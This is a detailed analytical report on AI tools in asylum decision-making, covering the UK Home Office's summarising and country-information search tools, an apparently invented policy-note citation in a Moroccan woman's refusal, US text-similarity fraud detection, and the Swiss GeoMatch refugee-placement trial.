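Specialists also score each summary for relevance, based on whether it includes the most important facts from the interview. A summary can't fail on a low relevance score alone, but specialists can still fail one with large gaps if they think it is useless for getting to know the case.

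The invented summary of the Iraqi man's interview might well pass, because it gives the basis of his claim and mostly agrees with the transcript. A specialist could lower its relevance score for omitting answer 47 and still pass it. Some of the 139 summaries that passed may therefore omit details that would matter to a credibility assessment. The relevance scores would give an idea of how many.

The criteria make some sense given the tool's stated purpose. A summary meant for orientation can leave out details that the caseworker can find in the transcript. But this is only reasonable if caseworkers read the transcript thoroughly, and the marking form can't be used to check whether they do.

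#### Why 9% and 22% are hard to compare

The Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate is higher in the live samples than in the pilot. The published figures are higher, but they measure different things. In the 2024 pilot, specialists read every summary and removed those that were inaccurate or had missing information. In general use, they read a sample and apply the newer criteria. Missing information alone can no longer fail a summary, but specialists can now fail an accurate one because they don't find it useful.

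The interviews also differed, because the pilot covered two units and the tool now covers the whole asylum system. The model may have changed too, since the Open Rights Group's January 2026 paper refers to ChatGPT-4 and its October report to GPT-4o. So the tool may have got worse since the pilot, or it may be as good as before and the test may be harder.

The live results are still the better guide to what caseworkers receive, because no specialist now removes the bad summaries first. Even at the lower rate of 15%, a caseworker who decides two claims a week would get a failing summary about every three weeks. A newer model might do much better, because OpenAI has released far more capable ones since GPT-4o came out in May 2024. These results therefore describe the Home Office's product and are weak evidence of how well a language model could do the job.

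### Do caseworkers read less of the transcript?

Ministers say that ACS saves 23 minutes per case and that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth sees a conflict between these claims. The pilot measured how much less time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, so they can save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

A defender of the tool could reply that it replaces only rereading. Caseworkers often return to an interview weeks or months later to write the decision, and the Home Office says the tool is meant to speed up "(re)familiarisation". Pilot users described the summary as a refresher. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers often or always followed the Home Office's "interview-decide" model. If the same person conducts the interview and decides the claim under this model, as the name suggests, most caseworkers have already heard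 the whole account.

The pilot's times don't settle the dispute, because the Home Office did not publish the average length of the transcripts. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 9,000-word transcript takes about 38 minutes to read. Caseworkers in the comparison group could have read it nearly twice in their 72 minutes. Those with ACS could have read it once in their 49 minutes and spent the other 11 on the summary and on looking things up, as the defender describes. But a 15,000-word transcript, or 50 pages of 300 words, takes more than an hour to read once, so a caseworker who spent 49 minutes on it must have skimmed or skipped parts of it.

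One finding from the pilot supports Illingworth. Some caseworkers told the evaluators that ACS saved them very little time because the summary had no references to the transcript. These caseworkers had presumably tried to find the passages it was based on. If caseworkers who check the summary save the least time, much of the average saving must come from those who check it less.

Contrary to the reply, caseworkers also can't safely skip rereading transcripts, because on a first reading they don't yet know which answers will matter. The Iraqi man's remark about keeping his answers brief seems trivial until the caseworker notices that he mentioned only one visit at screening. A caseworker who then went back to the transcript would probably find the remark, but the summary includes only the inconsistency and not the explanation. So an omission from the summary could still affect the decision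 even if caseworkers obeyed the rule and read every transcript once.

The reply is also weaker if the caseworker deciding the claim did not conduct the interview. British caseworkers leave the job so often that colleagues have to take over some of their cases. A caseworker who never met the applicant may get their first impression of the claim from the summary and then read the transcript with that impression in mind.

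The Home Office could test the argument cheaply by having caseworkers log their first reading of a transcript separately from any later rereading. In the pilot, caseworkers recorded only how long they spent reviewing a transcript. Asking them about details that appear only in the transcript would also show how closely they had read it.

#### Whether the system has become faster

Saving 23 minutes per case would free about 380 hours for every 1,000 cases, or roughly ten weeks of one person's work. The Home Office wrote that it needed a larger sample and the full costs of deployment before it could judge whether either tool was good value for money.

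According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the Open Rights Group compared official figures since April 2026 with those for the same period in 2025. The average monthly number of initial decisions had fallen by about 42%, and the mean time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. This doesn't show that ACS slows caseworkers down, because the number of decisions also depends on staffing, on which claims ministers prioritise and on changes in the law, and 23 minutes is very little compared with the months an applicant may wait. But ministers can't cite faster decisions as evidence that the tool works.

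### Training and monitoring

In March 2026, about a month before ACS came into general use, an MP asked whether the Home Office had issued procedures or guidance on its two language-model tools. Norris replied in April that all staff had completed a mandatory package called "AI for all" in 2025 and that caseworkers had received comprehensive training on APS, which had no standard operating procedure. He mentioned no training or procedure specific to ACS in the answer as Parallel Parliament reproduces it. The Open Rights Group complains of contradictory official statements, and two answers Norris gave on 28 April do contradict each other. In one, he said that ACS had become operational the day before. In the other, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces, he said that it was not yet operational.

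Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, call the general training inadequate and object that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the original material. That check is different from reading everything, which ministers would say caseworkers must do anyway. A caseworker can read the full transcript in June and write the decision from the summary in September without comparing the two.

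Spotting a missing fact also takes skill, because the caseworker has to know which facts that kind of claim should contain. New caseworkers may find a summary most helpful, but they are probably also the least likely to notice what it leaves out. They get nine weeks of initial training, a Home Office minister said in July, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about training for asylum application caseworkers* (2026). In Tuckett's 2025 survey, 60% of caseworkers disagreed that their training had equipped them to write refusals effectively.

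The department's routine quality checks don't examine the summaries. Reviewers look at a sample of finished decisions, with a target of 2%, and ask, among other things, whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted. They could notice that a decision letter ignores an interview answer only if they read the transcript closely, and even then they would have no particular reason to suspect the summarising tool.

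The specialists' sample covers the summaries, so the Open Rights Group overstates the case when it writes that ACS has no quality assurance. But sampling can only measure how often summaries fail. It won't stop a bad one from reaching a caseworker unless specialists happen to check it first.

Caseworkers are therefore the main protection against an individual bad summary, and the Home Office should learn about the errors they find through the feedback inbox. They reported seven problems in four months, while specialists found 45 failing summaries in a sample of 203. Some caseworkers probably correct errors without reporting them, since reporting takes time and managers set demanding targets for output. Others may not notice the errors. The inbox doesn't show how often each happens, so the small number of reports is not evidence that the tool works well.

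The Home Office says its analysts will do further evaluations. According to Illingworth, it has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are at an early stage. That is a poor reason to put off auditing a tool that caseworkers already use on real claims. The department's own evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages and a full evaluation after deployment.

The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend ACS. This would prevent faulty summaries from ACS, but some caseworkers might turn to other software. In Tuckett's 2025 survey, conducted before ACS was in general use, six of 252 caseworkers said they had used it, and 38 said they had used AI tools other than the department's two. Inspectors found evidence that staff had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.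 A caseworker who pastes a transcript into a public chatbot gets a summary that no specialist will sample and sends an applicant's account of persecution to an outside company.

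## Searching country information with AI, and errors found on appeal

Caseworkers check what an applicant says in their interview against country information. All British caseworkers have been able to search that information with Asylum Policy Search (APS), a tool that uses a language model, since July 2025, about nine months before ACS came into general use. APS answers questions from documents about whole countries, so an applicant who would notice a mistake in a summary of their own interview might easily miss one in an APS answer, even if the Home Office showed it to them.

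### Why choosing a passage is part of the judgement

British caseworkers usually start with a country policy and information note, or CPIN. A note typically covers one country and one kind of claim, such as claims by women who fear domestic violence, and has two parts. In the first, the Home Office assesses whether people in that position generally face a risk, whether the state protects them and whether they could move elsewhere in the country. The second collects evidence from sources such as UN reports, charities and newspapers. If no note answers a question, the caseworker can ask the department's researchers.

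Suppose the caseworker believes that a militia threatened the man from Iraq, and must decide whether he could live safely elsewhere in the country. These three passages appear many pages apart in a note invented for this example.

| Part of the note | Passage |
|---|---|
| Assessment | In general, a person who fears a militia can move to another province. |
| Evidence on armed groups | The militia has no bases in the north. |
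| Evidence on political activists | Militia members traced several opponents who had moved away, in two cases through relatives. |

The first two passages give a caseworker grounds for a refusal, while the third probably gives grounds to grant protection, since a one-in-ten risk of persecution is enough. A caseworker could therefore quote the note accurately in support of either decision. The man's claim depends on whether the caseworker decides he is more like "a person who fears a militia" or more like the opponents whom the militia traced. A caseworker who already doubts him after the interview may also stop reading at the first passage that supports a refusal.

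### From question to answer

With APS, the caseworker types a question into a chat window. The tool searches the CPINs and the researchers' replies to earlier requests, then summarises what it finds, with references to the notes. Systems of this kind usually split the documents into short passages and give the language model those closest in meaning to the question. According to Open Rights Group, the model is GPT-4o, the same one that writes ACS summaries. The Home Office says caseworkers can't decide a claim from the summary alone and need to open the full document.

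The search may miss a relevant passage, or the model may leave it out of the answer. If the caseworker asks whether someone who fears a militia can move within Iraq, the search will probably find the first passage in the table but may miss the third, which is about tracing opponents. An experienced caseworker would know to ask about tracing as well, but a new one may not. The Home Office says these searches are especially time-consuming for new caseworkers.

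APS answers include references, so they are easier to check than the ACS summaries in the pilot, which had none. A caseworker can follow a reference and see within a minute or two whether the note supports the answer. But the references lead only to passages that APS used. To find a passage that APS left out, the caseworker has to read beyond the cited text, and the rule about opening the full note doesn't ensure that caseworkers open it. A caseworker who uses the table of contents to look for that passage will at least see that the note has a section on political activists. But a caseworker who used to search the notes by keyword would have skipped the headings too, so the effect of APS depends partly on what it replaced.

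Open Rights Group objects that APS produces "summaries of summaries", because the notes already condense other sources. It also says that the notes are slow to be updated and that APS draws almost entirely on Home Office documents. But caseworkers relied heavily on those notes before APS, and an outdated note misleads them whether or not they find it through APS. The group's point about unusual claims is stronger, because a model's answer can obscure a gap in the notes. If a note on religious minorities never mentions a small sect from one district, a caseworker can spot the gap fairly easily from the contents page. A model may instead give a fluent answer about religious minorities in general, and the caseworker may not realise that it isn't about the sect.

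Outside experts check some of the notes. An advisory group that works with the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration considered reviews of Home Office material on Afghanistan and Colombia in December 2025, and has invited tenders for reviews of the material on Syria and Bangladesh. These reviewers can find a mistake in a note, but they don't see the answers APS produces from it when a caseworker asks a question. Alsherif and Deen want the advisory group to look at AI summaries of country information too.

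### The pilot

The Home Office tested APS between October and December 2024 in two decision-making units, again chosen because they were available. Fifty caseworkers used the tool and logged 270 cases, while 30 worked as usual and logged 214. According to the Home Office, caseworkers using APS spent 37 minutes less per case on country information, saving about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

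The two groups had a similar mix of cases, which makes this comparison better than the one for ACS, but the evaluation doesn't report whether the caseworkers were equally experienced. If the comparison group had more newcomers, some of the 37 minutes could be due to their inexperience. Caseworkers also reported their own times. Without the comparison group's average time, we can't tell whether APS cut the work by a fifth or by half.

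Caseworkers with APS logged 5.4 cases each, while those without it logged 7.1. Perhaps the APS group worked fewer hours or logged cases less carefully. The case counts therefore don't support the reported saving, though they don't show that APS slowed anyone down either.

Users said that APS gave them sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. If a caseworker asks three questions in a case, each with an 82% chance of getting a sufficient answer, the chance that at least one answer falls short is about 45% (1 − 0.82³), so caseworkers would often have to go to the notes for more. Such failures are fairly harmless because the caseworker knows about them. But the 82% must include some answers that seemed sufficient only because the caseworker didn't know what was missing.

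In the survey after the pilot, 79% of the 39 respondents were confident that APS represented the notes accurately, and two people were not. Only 54% said they would keep using it, so some apparently trusted the tool without finding it very useful. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly. Three quarters thought it could be improved, for instance by adding more sources. The Home Office replied that it had deliberately limited the tool's functions to avoid over-reliance.

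None of these figures measures accuracy. To measure it, specialists would have to compare a sample of answers with the full notes and count the false statements and important omissions. As with ACS, a similar proportion of sampled decisions passed in both groups, but a reviewer would notice a missing passage only by searching the notes again.

### What inspectors and caseworkers found

In the 2025 inspection of asylum casework, Tuckett wrote that the "effectiveness and reliability" of APS, an approved AI tool that all the adult decision-making units had by July 2025, "were varied". The finding comes with no examples or error rate, so it could mean wrong answers, slow service or both. Managers said few staff knew about APS because it launched around the same time as Microsoft's Copilot, which caseworkers may not use in asylum interviews or decisions.

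In Tuckett's survey of caseworkers, 95 of 252 respondents had used APS by early August 2025. When asked whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 72 respondents agreed, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. Fewer agreed that the tools had helped their productivity (55, with 38 disagreeing). The questions covered every AI tool, including ones the department hadn't approved, and at least 28 people gave an opinion on accuracy although they had reported using no AI tool. The survey therefore only loosely supports the inspectors' word "varied", but its results are less positive than the pilot's.

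In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that the department logs every question caseworkers ask, that the questions can be audited and that specialists continue to test the tool, as Parallel Parliament records. Open Rights Group concluded in October that nobody checks the quality of the text APS generates. Both could be right if specialists put test questions to APS but don't review the answers caseworkers receive. The log would be a good place to start reviewing those answers, but Norris mentioned only questions. If the answers aren't saved, an auditor would have to ask the questions again and might get different answers.

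The model may also change soon. OpenAI told Wired that it would retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If this includes the version that the Home Office uses, APS will need a new model, and the 2024 pilot will have tested a version of the tool that no longer exists. Bot Mutiny also reports that the borders inspectorate, which is planning next year's inspections, has asked Open Rights Group for more information about both tools.

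### The missing note on Morocco

A Moroccan woman came to the UK with her child and claimed asylum. She described a forced child marriage, rape and years of severe violence, and feared that her husband, a powerful man with a criminal record, would kill her if she went back. The Home Office's refusal letter cited a July 2021 CPIN that supposedly showed that Morocco gave women in her position enough protection.

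The Upper Tribunal judge couldn't find the note, according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, which summarises a Guardian report from July 2026. It wasn't in the public records, and the department's own country information team couldn't confirm that it existed. The judge concluded that the note had apparently never existed and wrote that the references to it "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence". He said that if AI had invented the note, this was an extremely serious failing, and he compared relying on such a document to relying on bogus evidence.

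The Home Office first pointed to an archive, but the note wasn't there. It later produced an unpublished internal note that it hadn't disclosed during the proceedings. This note didn't find Morocco generally safe for women facing domestic violence or forced marriage. It described widespread child marriage and recorded that Moroccan law doesn't explicitly make marital rape a crime. A Home Office spokesperson didn't address the judge's remarks about AI and said that the department assesses every claim individually on the latest evidence. In late July the woman's appeal was still before the Upper Tribunal.

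Nobody has shown that APS, or any other particular tool, produced the false reference. Bot Mutiny notes that Wired, which also reported the case, didn't say whether either of the department's two tools was involved. A refusal issued before the APS pilot began in October 2024 would rule out APS, but The Law Platform doesn't give the date of the refusal.

A public chatbot is a plausible source of the mistake. Chatbots can readily invent a convincing title and date, and Tuckett found evidence that caseworkers had improperly used ChatGPT and Copilot in decision letters. APS seems somewhat less likely because it searches real notes, though its model could still have garbled a reference. A caseworker could also have made the mistake without AI, for example by taking the internal note for a published one or by copying a paragraph from a colleague's letter. Confusing the two kinds of note would explain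 why nobody could find a published one, but not why the letter drew a conclusion that the internal note didn't support.

The note cited in the letter does not exist, so whoever included the reference, whatever its source, had not opened the note. A caseworker who followed the APS rule would have discovered this at once. If a chatbot did invent the note, the Home Office delegated part of the judgement to software, which supplied the finding that Morocco could protect the woman, and the caseworker signed it unchecked.

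### What an appeal can catch

A false citation is one of the easiest errors to prove, because anyone can look up its title and date, but someone still has to do it. If the Moroccan case took the usual route, a First-tier judge and lawyers for both sides had the letter before the Upper Tribunal judge searched for the note.

An omission is much harder to find. Suppose APS leaves out the passage about traced opponents, and the caseworker refuses the Iraqi man's claim because he could live in the north. The refusal letter correctly quotes a real note, but neither the man nor the judge sees the caseworker's question or APS's answer. A good lawyer may read the whole note, find the passage and win the appeal. Even then, the case will look to the judge like an ordinary disagreement about which evidence matters more, and no one will learn that APS contributed to the mistake. If the man has no lawyer,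 the passage may never come up.

A Home Office unit reviews a limited number of appeals before they reach a judge and can withdraw the refusal. According to Tuckett, 74% of the asylum refusals it withdrew in 2024 had been wrong or partly flawed. A withdrawal spares the applicant a hearing, but no judge then explains in public what went wrong.

Appeals are even less useful for finding mistakes in the applicant's favour, because people rarely appeal against a grant of protection. In August and September 2025, Home Office reviewers sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 contained too little evidence to support a decision. Tuckett doesn't link these cases to AI, but they show that a poorly supported grant can go unnoticed until someone reviews it. A misleading APS answer could lead to another such grant.

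The number of AI errors that judges report is a poor estimate of how many there are, because it mostly reflects false citations in contested cases.

### Lawyers, translations and judges

Most known AI errors in British courts come from the people who appear before them. By late October, the barrister Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases across all areas of law in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

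An immigration barrister cited a Court of Appeal judgment called *Y (China)* and, relying on "ChatGPT research", assured the Upper Tribunal that it was real. When the judges asked for a copy, he handed in internet printouts. He then said he had meant another case, *YH (Iraq)*, but later accepted that it wasn't relevant. EIN reports that the tribunal found he had acted without integrity, honesty or competence. In a separate case, two Honduran sisters said a gang had threatened them. The Independent reported that their barrister cited an authority that ChatGPT had previously misused. A recurring error like this is better evidence of AI use than the style of a letter, which is harder to judge.

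The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) deals with false citations in two applications for judicial review ("UK" refers to an anonymous claimant). EIN explains that the lawyers had cited invented cases to support established rules of immigration law. Such errors may get through because a lawyer who knows that a rule is correct has little reason to doubt a case that seems to confirm it. A caseworker who believes that Morocco is safe could make the same mistake with a policy note.

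A court can act on a false citation without establishing where it came from. In *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, Mach (November 2026) reported on a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The Federal Court judge said the adjudicator's error undermined the decision. Similarly, the woman from Morocco could challenge her refusal because the note didn't exist, without showing that a chatbot had invented it.

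Applicants also use AI for their evidence. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a First-tier Tribunal case in which ChatGPT had translated a witness's letter, and the tribunal considered how much weight to give the letter. A bad translation can turn "they asked about him" into "they asked him", which would put the applicant at home during a raid he only heard about. A qualified translator can check the original letter, but an applicant may have used ChatGPT because he couldn't afford a translator. A judge who gives the letter little weight could then be discounting a truthful witness.

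Judges may use AI too. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales includes summarising long texts as a possible use, with a warning to check that the summary is accurate. Summaries are attractive because an appeal bundle can run to hundreds of pages. But if the Iraqi man's lawyer found the passage that APS left out and included it in the bundle, a judge who relied on a summary could still miss it.

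## Sorting cases, placing people and predicting outcomes

The dialect test, the phone report and the two British language-model tools each help a caseworker with one applicant's claim. Authorities also have software that can use many people's records to flag a claim worded like others or to recommend where a refugee should live. The sociologist Derya Ozkul says in Context's *Algorithms tested on migrants should worry citizens too* that no country automates the asylum decision itself. But researchers have built programs that try to predict the decision from past cases.

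### Flagging copied text

In the United States, asylum applicants tell their story on a form, in English and often without a lawyer. Some of these stories are false, and a dishonest firm can file the same one for dozens of clients. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, studied applications from fiscal years 2010 to 2014 and recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopt tools to detect patterns of fraud.

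In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed a program called Asylum Text Analytics, used by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that handles asylum applications outside the courts. The program scanned the narrative sections of the forms for "common language patterns" that might indicate plagiarism, according to a DHS description quoted in Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a study by campaigners who want USCIS to stop using such tools, reports that the program searched millions of applications and that USCIS has not explained how it told fraud from ordinary shared wording.

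Software can compare texts by looking for identical wording, which catches careless copying but misses paraphrases. It can also convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for sentences with similar numbers. This second method would match "four men came to my shop at night and said they would kill my son" with "armed men entered my store after dark and threatened my boy's life". It would also match honest statements from two shopkeepers threatened by the same gang.

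Because the program compares every application with every other, even rare coincidences can produce many false matches. A million applications form about 500 billion pairs. If only one in ten million pairs of unrelated, honest stories looked alike, the program would still produce about 50,000 false matches. The real rate is unknown, but a program on this scale needs either a very strict threshold for matches or many staff to check them.

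A genuine match doesn't show who copied the text. In October 2026 a court in Florida sentenced six people over a conspiracy that included a sham immigration business. The business had filed boilerplate asylum claims without its clients' knowledge and locked them out of their online accounts, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Highlights Asylum Fraud Prosecutions, Warns Fraudsters Face Felony Charges* (2026). A program could have flagged each of those clients for a text they had never seen. WBAP's *Copy-Paste Asylum Claims?* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement is seeking $725,816 from two lawyers it accuses of filing 182 fraudulent documents in 86 asylum cases. Copied text is generally better evidence about whoever prepared the form than about the applicant, so a cluster of matching claims is a good reason to investigate the firm behind them.

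Critics also worry about applicants who write English badly. Mao and colleagues cite research in which tools for detecting cheating in education wrongly flagged the work of non-native writers. The best-known of these tools judge how predictable the wording is, so a program that looks for overlaps may not make the same errors. But it could still flag a true account, because an applicant who fills in a form alone in a foreign language may borrow sentences from a friend's application if she doesn't trust her own.

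Officers review the matches, but it is unclear what they do next. Refugees International asked DHS in December 2022 how officers used the program's reports, and went to court about two years later because it had received no answer. It also wants to know whether applicants get a chance to explain a match. USCIS doesn't tell applicants that a tool has flagged them, according to Mao and colleagues. A finding of fraud can lead to a refusal, a lifetime ban from the country or prosecution.

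*Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) reports that DHS shut the program down by the end of 2024, but warns that the department had also removed some tools from its public inventory only because it decided they weren't AI. A very similar tool seems to have been in use in 2026. DHS's inventory for 2025 came out in January and was analysed in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). In what is apparently the same inventory, Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* found a "Sentence Similarity Model" that the refugee and asylum directorate uses to find similar language across applications. It may be the old program renamed or a replacement.

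### What sorting changes before anyone reads the claim

An officer who opens a file marked "matches 14 other applications" starts looking for signs of copying before reading the story. In an interview, the applicant can at least add details that no template contains. But under a US rule of July 2026, officers may refer some applicants to an immigration court without interviewing them. The civil rights organisation MALDEF (2026) objects that this lets officers judge credibility from the paper application alone. If an officer relied on a text match when choosing whom to refer, the applicant's first chance to explain the match might be before a judge in removal proceedings.

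The order in which officials take cases can affect the outcome even more than a flag. When BAMF went from protecting nearly all Syrians to protecting very few, two brothers with the same story could have received opposite decisions because a manager or a program had put one file ahead of the other in the queue. Both decisions could still have been correct, since the law requires officials to assess the risk at the time of the decision.

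Early and late interviews both have drawbacks for applicants. In 2018 USCIS began interviewing its newest applicants first, partly to deter people from filing weak claims just to work legally during a long wait. Those already waiting had to wait longer, and over a long wait witnesses move away and memories fade. Applicants near the front get an answer sooner but have less time to find a lawyer or have documents sent from home. A sorting program that puts "simple" claims first therefore affects how well people can present their cases, even though it doesn't decide who is a refugee.

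The risks of sorting documents within a file are less obvious. USCIS uses a program that labels scanned evidence so that officers can find it. According to Alma, DHS credits the program with saving about 24 million page scrolls between September 2021 and May 2022. The effect of a labeling mistake depends on what the officer does when a document isn't under its expected label. If a medical report is labeled "other", a hurried officer may miss it and conclude that the applicant never sent it.

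### Placing refugees where they may find work

Switzerland has gone further in following software's recommendations, but on a different question, where people should live once they are granted protection. Its migration office, SEM, assigns them to one of the country's 26 cantons, and few move to another later, partly because the law restricts it. SEM normally follows quotas that give each canton a share of cases roughly in line with its population, from 17.9% for Zurich to 0.2% for Appenzell Innerrhoden, and it spreads several nationality groups in the same proportions. The officials don't meet the refugees, and they consider personal circumstances only for reasons such as close family ties or health needs.

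GeoMatch, a program by researchers at Stanford, ETH Zurich and other universities, recommends a canton in two steps. For each canton, it first predicts what share of the next three years a refugee would spend in work. It does this with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. The program learned from the employment records of earlier arrivals. Its inputs are gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. Swiss records don't contain education, work experience or knowledge of the local language, which would probably improve the predictions a lot.

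GeoMatch then looks for the assignment with the highest total employment that the quotas allow. This assignment may not give each person their best canton. An invented example with two refugees and two cantons, each with one free place, illustrates this.

| Predicted share of months in work | Canton X | Canton Y |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | 40% | 30% |
| Elif | 35% | 10% |

Both would do better in Canton X. If Farid goes there because his figure is the highest, the total is 50 (40 + 10). If Elif goes there instead, the total is 65 (35 + 30). The program recommends the second assignment because placement in Canton Y would lower Farid's figure by 10 points and Elif's by 25.

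Farid's chance of employment is now 30%, down from the 35% he could have expected if officials had tossed a coin, while Elif's rises from 22.5% to 35%. A program that maximises total employment will sometimes leave one person worse off, however accurate its predictions are. Whether this is fair to Farid is a political question, which SEM answered when it chose total employment as the goal.

Placement is harder in practice because refugees arrive one at a time. The last place in a small canton may suit a family arriving today but suit one arriving next week much better. GeoMatch therefore simulates future arrivals and recommends the canton that least disrupts the best placement plan for them.

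#### The Swiss trial

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, report what happened when SEM used the program. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly assigned each eligible case, a single person or a family, to one of two groups. GeoMatch recommended a canton for cases in the first group, while the computer picked one at random for the second from those with a free place, which roughly imitates the normal procedure. Both groups had identical but separate quotas, so GeoMatch couldn't do well simply by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. Neither the officials nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation they had received.

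The analysis covers 2,000 cases with 2,156 adults. Just over half came from Afghanistan and about a quarter from Turkey, and 16% were women. All had received protection before their placement, so the program did not affect who got asylum. None had a medical or family reason to live in a particular canton. Such "free" cases account for about a third of adults in Switzerland's fast-track procedure.

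Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about three and a half extra weeks of work per adult. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within families, the estimate was 1.95 points and the interval just included zero.

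The effect grew over time. Three years after placement, 47.7% of cases in the comparison group had at least one adult in work, and the GeoMatch group was 5.2 points higher (interval 1.1 to 9.25). The effect was also larger for later arrivals. People placed in 2022 and 2023 gained 3.9 points on the main measure, while the researchers found no clear effect for those placed in 2020 or 2021. They attribute this to the pandemic, because the program's predictions were based on an economy with open restaurants and hotels, where many refugees find their first jobs. The explanation is plausible, and they had warned of the problem in their plan, but they hadn't specified this comparison in advance, so the pooled estimate of 2.2 points is safer to rely on.

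The researchers who built GeoMatch also ran the evaluation. This is less worrying because they took the employment outcome from employers' reports in the government register and published their analysis plan before they received the data. The trial also provides a rare check on earlier forecasts. In 2018 the team applied its method to past arrivals and predicted a gain of about 11 points in employment at the end of the third year. The comparable gain for individuals in the trial was 4.6 points. The trial's stricter quotas and more limited data explain some of the gap, but a government that reads a similar forecast for a new tool should expect a smaller gain than predicted.

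Bansak and colleagues estimate that the extra employment brought the Swiss state about 27 times the cost of running the program, which they assume to be 50 francs per adult. The estimate excludes development costs.

#### What officials could override

Officials could reject any recommendation and did so in about 3% of cases. In their written reasons, they often cited family ties, reunification rules or medical needs that called for a particular canton.

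Officials accepted GeoMatch's recommendations about as often as random ones (96.5% against 97.3%), so the high acceptance rate doesn't show that they agreed with GeoMatch. They couldn't tell a good match from an arbitrary one. They could reject a recommendation and did so when they saw a specific obstacle, but otherwise the software in effect chose the location. Of the tools described so far, this is the clearest case of delegation, judged by whether a tool's output settles the question.

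Using a program to place people is also one of the easiest uses to defend, because officials gave up little judgement when the normal procedure is a quota and a random draw. A caseworker who followed a program's assessment of whether to believe an applicant would be giving up a judgement based on hours of interviews.

#### Why researchers could check the result

The researchers could run the trial without knowing the correct canton for any refugee. They only had to split people into two groups at random, wait three years and count who was working. A register records employment in every canton, so they could observe the outcome in both groups.

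An asylum authority rarely learns whether a decision was right, so it lacks the outcome data needed to train a program to predict whether a decision is right. Even perfect records of what happened to people after their return would cover only those whom officials had judged to be safe, so a program trained on them would have little information about the people officials had protected. A randomised trial would fill this gap, but it would be unethical because it would require sending some recognised refugees back to see whether they were harmed.

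### Predicting decisions from past cases

Authorities do have enormous numbers of past decisions. Much of the early interest in predicting decisions came from evidence that US judges disagreed sharply. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombians in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. In 2017 Daniel Chen and Jess Eagel trained a program on nearly half a million US asylum hearings held between 1981 and 2013. It predicted 82% of the decisions correctly, using only information available before each one. Facts about the judge and recent trends in rulings contributed more to its predictions than the details of the case.

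*Confronting Asylum Decision-making through Prototyping Sensemaking of Data and Participation* (Nielsen, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attempt in Denmark, using published summaries from the Refugee Appeals Board. The researchers used software to extract facts such as the applicant's nationality, religion, marital status and political involvement, and whether officials had noticed discrepancies in the account. They then trained several kinds of model on different combinations of these facts. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 82%. The best result came from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, using only nationality, gender and religion.

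The model scored 82% without any information about what had happened to anyone, but the paper doesn't report what share of the appeals failed. If 80% had failed, a program that always answered "refused" would have scored 80%, so the 82% could reflect a real pattern or almost none. The data were also limited, as Nielsen and colleagues stress. The board hears only cases that the immigration service has already refused, it doesn't publish all of them, and a summary leaves out most of what the board considered.

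More recent work applies language models to the decisions themselves. In 2023 Claire Barale and colleagues released AsyLex, a collection of 59,112 Canadian refugee documents from 1996 to 2022, and tested how well language models could predict outcomes from the text. Models already trained on similar legal documents did better than others. Studies of this kind use text that an official wrote after making the decision, so a phrase such as "the claimant's vague account" practically reveals the result. A model can therefore score well on written decisions but predict poorly from an interview transcript, which is all an authority would have when it needed the prediction. Newer models would face the same difficulty, even though they process text far better than those of 2023.

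#### What such a model learns

In all these studies, a prediction counts as accurate if it matches the official's decision. A predicted refusal therefore counts as accurate even if the official wrongly refused someone who later died.

In the Danish data, for example, nobody whom the board listed as having an unknown homeland won asylum on appeal between 2003 and 2020. A model trained on these data would quickly learn to predict refusal from "unknown homeland". But people without a recorded nationality are not all safe. Some are stateless, and others may have told the truth about a country that officials didn't believe they came from. In those cases "unknown" is partly the officials' own conclusion, so a model that treats it as a fact about the applicant reproduces their disbelief and is scored as accurate when it predicts refusal.

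Nationality and gender can be proper grounds for a decision, as they were in the EU court's 2024 ruling on Afghan women. The judges based that ruling on how women live in Afghanistan, whereas a model trained on older decisions would have learned only how often officials had granted such claims. It might have kept predicting refusals for some women after the ruling.

A sudden change in a country causes the same problem. A model trained on German decisions up to 2024 would have predicted protection for nearly every Syrian in 2025. GeoMatch's predictions failed similarly during the pandemic, but its developers could see the failure once the employment figures came in. If officials followed an asylum model's predictions, their decisions would match them and become the model's next training data, so the error could go unnoticed.

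#### Using prediction to find inconsistency

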